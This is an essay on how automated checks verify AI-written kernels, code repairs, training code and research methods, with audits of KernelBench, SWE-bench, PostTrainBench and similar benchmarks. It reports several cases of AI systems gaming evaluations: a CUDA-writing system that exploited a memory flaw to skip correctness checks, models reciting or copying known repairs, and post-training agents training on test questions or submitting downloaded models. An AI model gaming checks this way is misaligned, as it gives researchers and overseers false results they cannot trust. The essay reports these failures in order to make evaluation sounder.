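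Systems that search for a long time or train a model specifically for kernels have larger reported gains. *AutoKernel* (2026) lists average speedups of 3.12x for CUDA-L1 and 2.3x for KernelFoundry. Zhang's team expects that its protocol would change many published results substantially, so these averages are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. *FastKernels* (2026) compares new kernels with those in the software that companies use to run models, which is a more demanding reference. It also describes SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark that scores kernels against the chip's theoretical limit. This seems the most durable reference, because the limit doesn't depend on how well anyone has configured PyTorch.

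Even the stricter protocol let a few false results through. Zhang's team had two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four of them exploited the test. That is a low rate, but finding them required reading the code, because the timer and the test inputs had missed them.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of such a check involved Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues) described a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips, and improves them by repeated selection. The paper reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of 50 times or more on some operations. The company's announcement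 claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations.

Outside analysts tried to confirm the speedups but could not. Within days, Sakana said that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company apologized and promised a revision.

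The Stanford lab describes how a memory fault of this general kind works. The checker runs the reference first, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. The program then releases that memory, and the new kernel receives the same memory for its own output. A kernel that does nothing therefore still passes the check and gets an excellent time.

A Nikkei Asia report, which Techmeme carried as *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, quotes Ha's estimate that the true gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". The company published a fuller correction in September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. In it, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 after they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. That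 49% gain is within Ha's range, though it comes from a new experiment and not a re-scoring of the original kernels.

A few false results can produce a gap like that. Suppose that 98 of 100 kernels run as fast as before and two falsely appear to run 100 times as fast. The ordinary average speedup is then about 3, while the geometric mean, which Zhang's team uses, is only 1.10, and fast₁ is 2%. A single flaw in the checker can therefore distort the ordinary average more than the other two measures.

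### Timing a whole training run

The same method works for larger pieces of code. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from METR, has seven research engineering tasks. Each comes with a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 chips and a scorer to measure progress. Human experts, 61 in all, made 71 eight-hour attempts, and AI agents worked under the same conditions. On the task of speeding up a kernel, agents based on OpenAI's o1-preview and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat all nine experts who tried it. Across the seven tasks, though, people did slightly better than agents when both had eight hours. Most of the agents' solutions barely improved on the starting point, but the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as often as people did, and the scorer could pick out the rare success.

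These models are now old. Anthropic's repeated test, in which each new Claude model rewrites a small model's training code to run as fast as possible, gives a better idea of the change since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

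Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a script spends 90% of its time waiting for data, removing the wait makes it ten times as fast, but no well-tuned training run has that much waste. The comparison between models is sounder because they all started from the same code. The human figure is also useful, but it reflects at most a day's work, and a researcher with a week would presumably get well past 4.

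In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contestants try to train a GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text in the shortest time. They may change the training recipe as well as the code, so the finished model's outputs won't match the original's, and the checker uses the loss instead of comparing outputs number by number. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), 21 successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3 by May 2025. Some came from better use of the chip and others from changes to the model or its optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates.

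The benchmark asks AI agents to reproduce each record from the one before. Given 20 search steps each and no hints, the 2025 agents recovered at most 20% of the human speedup. In March 2026 Karpathy reported a gain on a closely related score, the time to train a small model to GPT-2's level. Changes found by his autoresearch agent cut it from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. The starting point was already well tuned, so 11% may be a better guide to ordinary research than 52-fold.

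A fixed loss target guards against saving time by training a worse model. But a recipe can meet the target and still work only for that model size, data set and target. Every change judged by its loss has this problem.

### Was the kernel worth optimizing?

A kernel can pass every test and still make almost no difference to the team's bill. If it takes up a share s of the total running time and becomes σ times as fast, the total falls by

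s · (1 − 1/σ)

Doubling the speed of a kernel that accounts for 10% of the time therefore saves 5%.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix multiplication kernel used to train its Gemini models 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. By the formula, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time. On a run that costs $100 million, the saving would still be $1 million.

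Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads and divided the running time between kernels that experts have already optimized heavily, such as matrix multiplication and attention, and kernels that a language model might plausibly improve. The improvable share was only 8.9% for a language model with 70 billion parameters answering queries, but 58.2% for a recommendation model that ranks products or posts. For the recommendation model, generated kernels were faster on 41.7% of a set of test tasks, and those faster kernels saved a median of 35.6% of the time. Multiplying the three figures gives an expected saving of about 8.6%. Applying the same success rate and median saving to the large language model gives 1.3%. That estimate may be too high, since the faster kernels on the single-operation tasks saved a median of only about 19%.

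The 1.3% figure for language models is based on the assumption that nobody can improve the heavily optimized kernels. AlphaEvolve's results are evidence against that. Its 23% gain was on matrix multiplication, and Google DeepMind also reported a speedup of up to 32.5% on FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel that experts had tuned for years. The 1.3% is therefore better read as an estimate for the easier targets than as an upper limit.

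Speed scores also miss memory use. Of the correct kernels that GPT-5.5 wrote for Zhang's team, 28% had a higher peak memory use than PyTorch, and a faster kernel is useless if the model no longer fits on the chip. Memory use is easy to measure, and a profiler automatically reports a kernel's share of the running time, so a team could add both to the score. But a profiler measures only the current workload. If the team with the shorter attention window abandons that window next month because the model does badly on long documents, the team will have no use for the kernel.

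## When do tests settle that research code is correct?

The kernel check works because the old code provides the right answer. New research code usually has no such reference, so someone has to write tests that specify what a correct program would do. These tests are easiest to write when someone has already noticed a particular fault.

### Scoring a bug fix

Suppose a team discovers that a misplaced index lets its model see the token it is supposed to predict. The team can test for this fault by changing one token in a text and checking that the model's outputs at all earlier positions stay the same, because they shouldn't depend on later tokens. The test fails on the faulty code and passes once the team fixes the index. The team also reruns its other tests, since a repair can break something else.

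SWE-bench scores repairs in the same way. Each problem comes from an issue, usually a bug report, that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved. There are two sets of tests, which Epoch AI calls Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the maintainers' own repair, while Pass-to-Pass tests pass on both. The Fail-to-Pass tests are needed because a test that the old code already passes can't be used to check whether a repair resolved the issue. The model receives the issue and the old code but not the tests, and its repair counts only if every test passes.

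Many of the original SWE-bench problems had unfair tests or vague descriptions, so in 2024 OpenAI asked engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### What the audits found

According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. Progress slowed near the top, with the best score on the Verified set rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems.

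In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which is not in the issue description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests check for three.

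OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% applies only to that group. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If correct repairs always failed on those 82, a model could score at most about 84% through ordinary repair work, and the best models were already close to that.

Models can also pass such tests from memory. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could recite the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named edit_only that the issue doesn't specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later release of the project had such a parameter. An unfair test therefore gives an advantage to a model that has seen the answer. Unfair tests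 lower the total score and memorization raises it, so it is hard to tell whether 80.9% was too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

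If so, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these are easy to pass without building the whole feature requested, because their tests cover too little of it. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

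| Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't state | Too low |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Tests cover too little of the requested behaviour | Too high |
| The model saw the repair during training | Too high |
| The model can look up the repair in the project's history | Too high |

An audit that starts from failed attempts will mostly reveal flaws that make scores too low. OpenAI's first audit worked this way, and its second relied partly on records of failures. Measuring how often tests accept a bad repair requires someone to read the repairs that pass.

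### Would the maintainers accept it?

In the study that found roughly half of passing repairs unacceptable, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to do this reading. They work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written repairs, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human repairs that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of those. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

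Some of the rejected repairs didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected repairs failed only on code quality. A script used for only one experiment has to be correct but doesn't have to be well written, so METR's headline figure probably overstates how often a repair that passes the tests would spoil a research result.

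METR also looked for the opposite error, where tests reject a repair that a maintainer would merge, and found it on only 1 of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed and judged repairs by whether they worked, which is an easier standard to meet than whether a maintainer would merge them.

A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the results and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that those four would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which would make later changes to that code harder to check. Four cases from an old model are not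 enough to show how large the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge is today.

### Bugs that leave a plausible run

Each of these tests started from an issue somebody had reported. A silent bug produces no error message, so nobody has a reason to report it.

Suppose nobody had noticed the misplaced index. The attention code processes text in blocks of 128 tokens, and the index is wrong only at the last position of each block. The model can see the next token there, so it soon learns to copy it, and its loss at that position falls to nearly zero. The other 127 positions work normally. If the average loss should be 3.0, the team sees 3.0 · 127/128, or about 2.98, which looks ordinary.

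The effect on the team's conclusion is much larger, because the loss falls slowly as compute increases. Suppose it is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, so that doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%. A new architecture with no real advantage, which needs the full 1,000 chip-hours, will then appear to reach 3.0 after

1,000 · (127/128)²⁰ ≈ 855 chip-hours

The bug alone looks like a saving of 14.5%. Measuring the loss on fresh text wouldn't expose it, because the measurement would use the same faulty code. The token-swapping test would expose it only if it swaps the token just after the end of a block. A quick version that uses a 50-token text would miss the bug because the text is too short to reach the end of a block.

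A mis-scaled loss can be just as hard to notice. Suppose a batch is too big for the chip's memory, so the code splits it into one piece of 100 tokens and another of 900. If the code averages the loss within each piece and then averages the two results, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as each token in the long one. The loss still falls, but the model learns too much from the short texts.

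Leaked test data can mislead a team even when the code has no bug. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions are in the training data and the model gets all of those right, a true score of 50% becomes 55%. Finding the leak requires comparing the benchmark's text with the training data.

In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to check training software before long runs. They tried five released models on up to three training frameworks each and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the system's checks for stable training. In one case, the loading code had swapped the rows and columns of some of the model's weight matrices. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell steadily and the run passed. In another, the loss mask, which selects the tokens a model learns from,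 left out the token that ends a reply, so training didn't teach the model to stop.

### Checks that don't rely on the loss

Checks that compared one part of the training process with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of those 32 silent problems. One of them runs a single training step and looks at the gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter changes. It computes

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

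where g is the gradient from the code under test, g_ref is the gradient from the model's official code, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Rounding keeps s above zero even for correct code, so Wen and colleagues first measure how much it varies for harmless reasons and fail the code when s is more than four times that. In the cases they examined, steps with no known defect reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and those that failed because of a known defect were at 4.35 or more. The limit separated the two groups, though with little room to spare.

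This check can't be used when there is no official code to compare with, which is usually the case for a new research idea. The team could write a slow, simple version of its attention and use that as the reference. But if the same person writes both versions and has misunderstood where the window should end, the two will match even though both are wrong.

Tests can also check properties that any correct model should have. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that runs 18 such tests on one batch of data. One test replaces a single example in the batch and checks that the outputs for the others stay the same. This test found a bug in timm, a widely used library of image models, where the prediction for one image depended on which other images were in the batch.

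Gwardys tested the tool by inserting 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 models that had not been used to develop it. Running one training step and checking that the loss was finite caught almost none of the bugs. Training repeatedly on a single batch to see whether the loss drops, a commonly recommended check, caught 22%. The tool caught 78%. However, Gwardys chose which bugs to insert. Of 28 real cases from the programming forum Stack Overflow, only three were of a kind that such a tool could find, partly because many faults are in the data handling or elsewhere in the training code.

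Tools that monitor training can catch more of those bugs. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Training with Confidence*, infer invariants, which are conditions that should hold throughout a run. For example, two chips with copies of the same parameters should keep them identical. Their system detected 18 of 20 real silent errors they had reproduced. *TTrace* (2025) reports finding all 11 known silent bugs that its researchers recreated in Nvidia's training software, and three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. These rates are encouraging, but they mostly come from bugs already found by other means. The share of all silent bugs that the tools would catch is unknown, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

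### Crashes and code review

A crash is much easier to work with, because it is clear whether each attempted repair worked. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. This is one incident that the company chose to publish, but agents should do well on this kind of problem.

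Code review can find faults that no test covers. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service. That is a substantial gain, because the engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have got through. The reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often it objects to sound code, since a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug. The bugs in the analysis had caused visible trouble in a running product, and the reviewer might do better or worse on a silent error in an experiment.

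### Reproducing a published result

Some research code can be checked against the numbers in a published paper. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code and data and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks that a program can score. Anthropic reports that success rates on CORE-Bench went from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

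Rerunning code is a useful check of whether it produces the published numbers, because a lot of research code doesn't. But code that reproduces them can still be wrong. If the team published its leaky attention code, anyone who reran it would get the same 855 hours.

An independent rewrite would be a better test, because a second programmer probably wouldn't repeat the misplaced index and so wouldn't reach the claimed saving. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, asks agents to write the code for 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The result can differ from the original in many legitimate ways, so a language model grades it against a rubric of several thousand items that the papers' authors helped to write. The best agent at release, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by human researchers reached 41% after 48 hours,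 compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1, which, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now far out of date.

More recently, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and money for computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, mainly because the agents chose data and experiments poorly and drew conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

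## What does a better metric prove about hyperparameters and architectures?

Once a team's code is correct, a program can compare training recipes by validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training, whether the recipes differ in learning rate or in architecture. But the same drop in loss is much stronger evidence for a new learning rate than for a new architecture, because the learning rate only has to work in the team's own next run, while a better architecture should also work in other people's runs, on other data and in larger models.

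### Tuning as a search

A hyperparameter search looks for the settings h that minimize

L_val(h; C, D)

where L_val is the validation loss of a model trained with settings h on data D using compute C. A program can run the whole search by training a model with each of many settings and keeping the one with the lowest loss. C and D have to stay fixed, because almost any model improves with more training, and training text that resembles the validation text lowers the loss without making the settings any better. With both fixed, the lowest loss answers the team's actual question, which is what settings suit this model, this data and this budget.

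Karpathy's autoresearch extends the search from a few settings to the whole training script. As VentureBeat describes it, the agent gets a script and a compute budget, typically five minutes on one chip. It makes a change, such as a new learning rate or an extra layer, and trains the model. It keeps the change if the validation loss falls and reverts it otherwise. One overnight run completed 126 experiments. The score is the loss in bits per byte of text, so a model can't improve it merely by splitting the text into different tokens. The agent may not edit the code that loads the data or computes the score.

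The time limit makes the result specific to the machine. The newsletter writer adlrocha points out in *Auto-research* that the agent optimizes for one particular chip and that its results don't transfer to other chips. A faster chip can do more training steps in five minutes, so a larger model or a different learning rate may do best on it. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best model this machine can train in that time.

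### How many runs a small gain needs

The smallest gain a team can confirm depends on how much the loss varies between seeds. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared transformer variants and gave each one five short runs. For most variants, the standard deviation of the loss was between 0.002 and 0.01, so 0.004 is a reasonable value for an example.

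To find out whether a new recipe is better, a team can train both recipes several times and compare the averages. A test at 5% significance wrongly reports a difference in 5% of the cases where there is none. The test's power is the share of real differences that it detects. For 5% significance and 80% power, each recipe needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/d)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the true gain. With s = 0.004, a gain of 0.005 takes about 10 runs per recipe, and a gain of 0.002 takes about 63.

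Gains this small can be worth having. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), as in the example of the leaky attention code, then lowering a loss of 3.0 by 0.005 is equivalent to using about 3% more compute, or $3 million on a $100 million run. Large gains are much easier to confirm. In the comparison by Narang and colleagues, replacing the nonlinear function inside each layer with one called SwiGLU lowered the early loss from 2.182 to 2.127. That is more than ten times the spread between seeds, so one run of each would have been enough to confirm the gain. Another replacement, GeLU, lowered the loss by only 0.003, which could easily be luck.

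Testing many changes makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose a team tests 1,000 changes, of which 20 bring a real gain of 0.005 and the rest do nothing. With 10 runs each, the test detects about 16 of the real gains, but it also reports a difference for about 49 of the 980 useless changes. The team will drop the half or so of those 49 that look harmful, which leaves about 25 false improvements alongside the 16 real ones. With only one run each, the test would find about 3 of the 20 real gains and still report about 25 false ones.

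A stricter threshold would let fewer false improvements through. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but a team testing 1,000 changes would then need about 31 runs of each to keep the same power. Repeating the test with new seeds on only the 41 apparent improvements would take less compute. About 13 of the real gains would pass again, along with fewer than one of the false ones.

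Autoresearch's keep-or-revert rule has no such second test. If none of the 126 changes had any effect, about four would still set a new record by chance, and the agent would keep them. But some of the changes Karpathy's agent found must have helped, because together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11% in a separate measurement.

### Untuned baselines

More seeds don't help if one recipe had an unfair advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but several of them took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3. When Wen and Hall's team tuned just the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters,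 a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

After the team tuned every optimizer separately, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. The team also found that which of two optimizers is ahead can change during a run, because their loss curves may cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Researchers who stop their runs early to save money may therefore choose the wrong optimizer.

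Even careful comparisons can disagree. A study by Semenov and colleagues ranked the Mars optimizer above Muon, while Wen, Hall and colleagues found the reverse in the same period. Wen's team attributes most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text used for each parameter update. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with 100,000 or fewer. If Wen's team is right, the best optimizer depends partly on how many chips a team has.

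Researchers also disagree about what a fair comparison is. Narang and colleagues used the same settings for nearly every variant, arguing that a useful change should work without special tuning. They made an exception for the Universal Transformer and tried 25 configurations of it. Only two improved on its initial loss of 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still well above the standard transformer's 2.182. For optimizers, however, shared settings would clearly be unfair. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Shared settings show whether a change helps someone who adds it to an existing recipe, while separate tuning shows how good the change can be, but only if both sides are tuned equally.

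### Gains at other sizes

AdamW needed about 1.4 times as many training tokens as the best optimizers at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion. A team that tested only the small model would have expected to save 29% of its training tokens on the larger one, but would have saved 9%.

In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested dozens of architecture changes on a model with 223 million parameters and found that most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that did help were minor changes, added parameters or computation, or came from the same codebase that the team used for its tests. Faulty reimplementation could also explain these results, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

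Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications (the paper counts 20 because it includes the baseline). They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 23 billion tokens with shared settings and scored them by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The baseline averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points between seeds. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven were in between. Only two of the six improvements remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. One of those two, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

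The title's conclusion is a little stronger than these numbers support. At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They all share one baseline run, so an unusually poor baseline run would make all seven look good, but even 0.9 points is more than four times the spread measured at the smaller size. With one run per modification, the corrected test would also miss a true gain of half a point about 70% of the time, so some of the modifications that failed it may be small but real improvements. The order of the seven changed a lot between the two sizes, so the smaller runs better predicted whether a modification helps than which one helps most.

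Zhao's team also found changes that reduced accuracy far more than you would expect from their loss. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid function raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy by 16 points. The team concludes that a ranking by loss alone would miss such failures. That seems overstated, since 2.4% is many times the usual spread between seeds, and the loss would still have ranked the sigmoid version below the baseline. But no one would have predicted such a large drop in accuracy from the loss alone.

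### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch, a system that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe, automates the search for architectures. It works on linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Language models propose a design, write the code, train the model and analyze the result, and later proposals build on earlier high scorers. The baseline is DeltaNet, an existing linear attention design. The score for each candidate is

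fitness = ⅓ · [S(loss gain) + S(benchmark gain) + judge]

where S squeezes each gain over DeltaNet into a range from 0 to 1. The last term is a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance. S flattens out as gains get larger, so the judge's opinion counts for relatively more late in the search.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and then trained five at 1.3 billion. The system also filters for bugs like the one in the leaky attention code. It discards any candidate whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline's as a probable leak. The misplaced index lowered the loss by less than 1%, so it would have passed this filter, but the system also runs a token-swapping test at 340 million parameters.

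When the paper first appeared, commenters asked whether so many rounds of selection on the same benchmarks had led to overfitting. At 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search and by 0.29 points on six new ones. For the best finalist, the gains were 1.52 and 0.25. Xu and colleagues take the positive figure on the new benchmarks as evidence against overfitting. It is weak evidence, because all five finalists are compared with the same DeltaNet run, and 0.29 is not much more than the 0.21-point spread that Zhao and colleagues measured between seeds at a similar size. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it overall in the same comparison, so either that improvement doesn't hold in this setting or differences of half a point don't mean much.

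The comparison also gave every model the same number of training tokens, although the new designs train more slowly. DeltaNet processed 5,063 tokens per second and the finalists processed 3,426 to 4,168, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the same chip-hours. A team that wants to save chip-hours, like the one with the shorter attention window, might well be better off with DeltaNet.

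Xu's team found that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and concludes that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But false discoveries also grow linearly, since each new candidate has roughly the same chance of passing by luck. The better evidence comes from applying the search's design rules to other model families. Two gained only 0.35 and 0.14 points, but a third, GLA, gained 2.05 points at 340 million parameters. The GLA gain is hard to attribute to chance, even though the team reports a selected variant.

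### Two benchmarks for agents

Kirgis and colleagues list autoresearch, PostTrainBench and MLS-Bench as work that a verifier can score. The two benchmarks differ in how much a high score proves.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) covers post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 chip, and its score is the finished model's result on the target. *TrainExplorer* (2026) explains that seven benchmarks and four base models give 28 combinations. At release, the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official assistant versions of the models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that raised scores by giving the agent a more structured way to search for data, plan and train.

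Because the agent knows its target in advance, a high score shows only that the model is good at that target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one small model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions. That beat the official version of the model, which also has to be good at many other things. Some agents raised their scores without any new method, either by training on the test questions or by downloading an existing assistant model and submitting it.

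In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to score the method itself. Each of their 140 tasks lets the agent change one component, such as an optimizer or an attention block, while the evaluation code stays fixed. Each task includes at least three strong human methods, and the team first had to reproduce their published results in the same code. It also has at least three test settings, such as different data sets or model sizes, and a limit on the number of parameters. On each metric, the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 50. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, so a method that scores 90, 90 and 10 gets 43, whereas an ordinary average would give 63.

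The best human methods average 42.6 because different methods do best in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five agents, averaged 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 after up to three tests per task. It outscored the best human methods in optimization, by 50.1 to 41.3, and in robotics. Stronger models have appeared since, and three tests is far fewer than the 126 experiments autoresearch ran in one night.

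More tests can also lead to a worse method. Lyu and colleagues ran longer searches with one of the three settings hidden. An evolutionary search and a method that trains the model during the search both held or raised their scores on the visible settings, while their scores on the hidden one fell. When the team removed the limit on parameters, some submissions beat the best human method just by making the model bigger.

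On five tasks about training language models, Lyu's team also let agents divide a compute budget among trial models of different sizes, much as a research team would. Four of the five agents did worse than under the fixed protocol, and the one that improved used little of its budget.

### From a lower loss to a better method

The recipe with the shorter attention window reaches a loss of 3.0 in 800 chip-hours instead of 1,000. Under the same assumption about loss and compute, this is equivalent to a loss about 0.033 lower for equal compute, or eight times the spread between seeds. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the recipe was the best of a great many tried, but resolving the other doubts would take different runs.

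| What might explain the lower loss | Runs that would test it |
|---|---|
| The team picked the luckiest of many candidates | Repeat the finalists with new seeds |
| The old recipe had poor settings | Tune both recipes with the same number of trials |
| The new model is bigger or slower | Match parameters, and compare at equal chip-hours |
| The gain comes from some other change | Remove one change at a time |
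| The gain depends on the team's code | Reimplement it in a second codebase |
| The gain depends on the data | Train on other text and with more tokens per parameter |
| The gain exists only at this size | Repeat at several sizes and see whether it shrinks |
| The lower loss doesn't make the model more useful | Test the finished models on benchmarks that played no part in the search |

A program could schedule and score nearly all of this. The original claim was based on two runs. Testing two recipes at three sizes on two data sets, with three seeds each, takes 36 runs, and trying 20 settings for each recipe at each size adds another 120.

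Small runs can't establish how a method will perform at a size nobody has tried. Lyu and colleagues sensibly shrink a task only if the known methods keep their published order at the smaller size, but a new method may not scale the way the known ones do. The optimizer results show how uncertain extrapolation is. If the speedup over AdamW falls in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, from 1.4 at the smallest size to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, it disappears at around 2.5 billion. If the advantage instead shrinks by the same proportion with each doubling of model size, it never reaches zero, and a model with 11 billion parameters would still train about 2.5% faster. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a variant of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2, so at least one team with a lot of money at stake expected the gain to last.

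## How long does a verdict take at each step, and what does it cost?

Each verdict takes time and money, even when a program does all the scoring. Verification latency, the time from finished work to a verdict on it, ranges from seconds for a kernel to years for a research direction.

### From seconds to years

KernelBench runs each new kernel 108 times. If one run takes 7 milliseconds, as in the enlarged ReLU task, this takes about 0.8 seconds, and the reference takes a similar time. Compiling the kernel often takes longer than that. A test suite for research code usually takes minutes, though this is a rough estimate because projects differ.

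The length of a training run is easier to calculate. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use the standard approximation

operations ≈ 6 · parameters · tokens

For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Training takes about four more operations per parameter to compute the gradients. This estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, which matters more for long texts.

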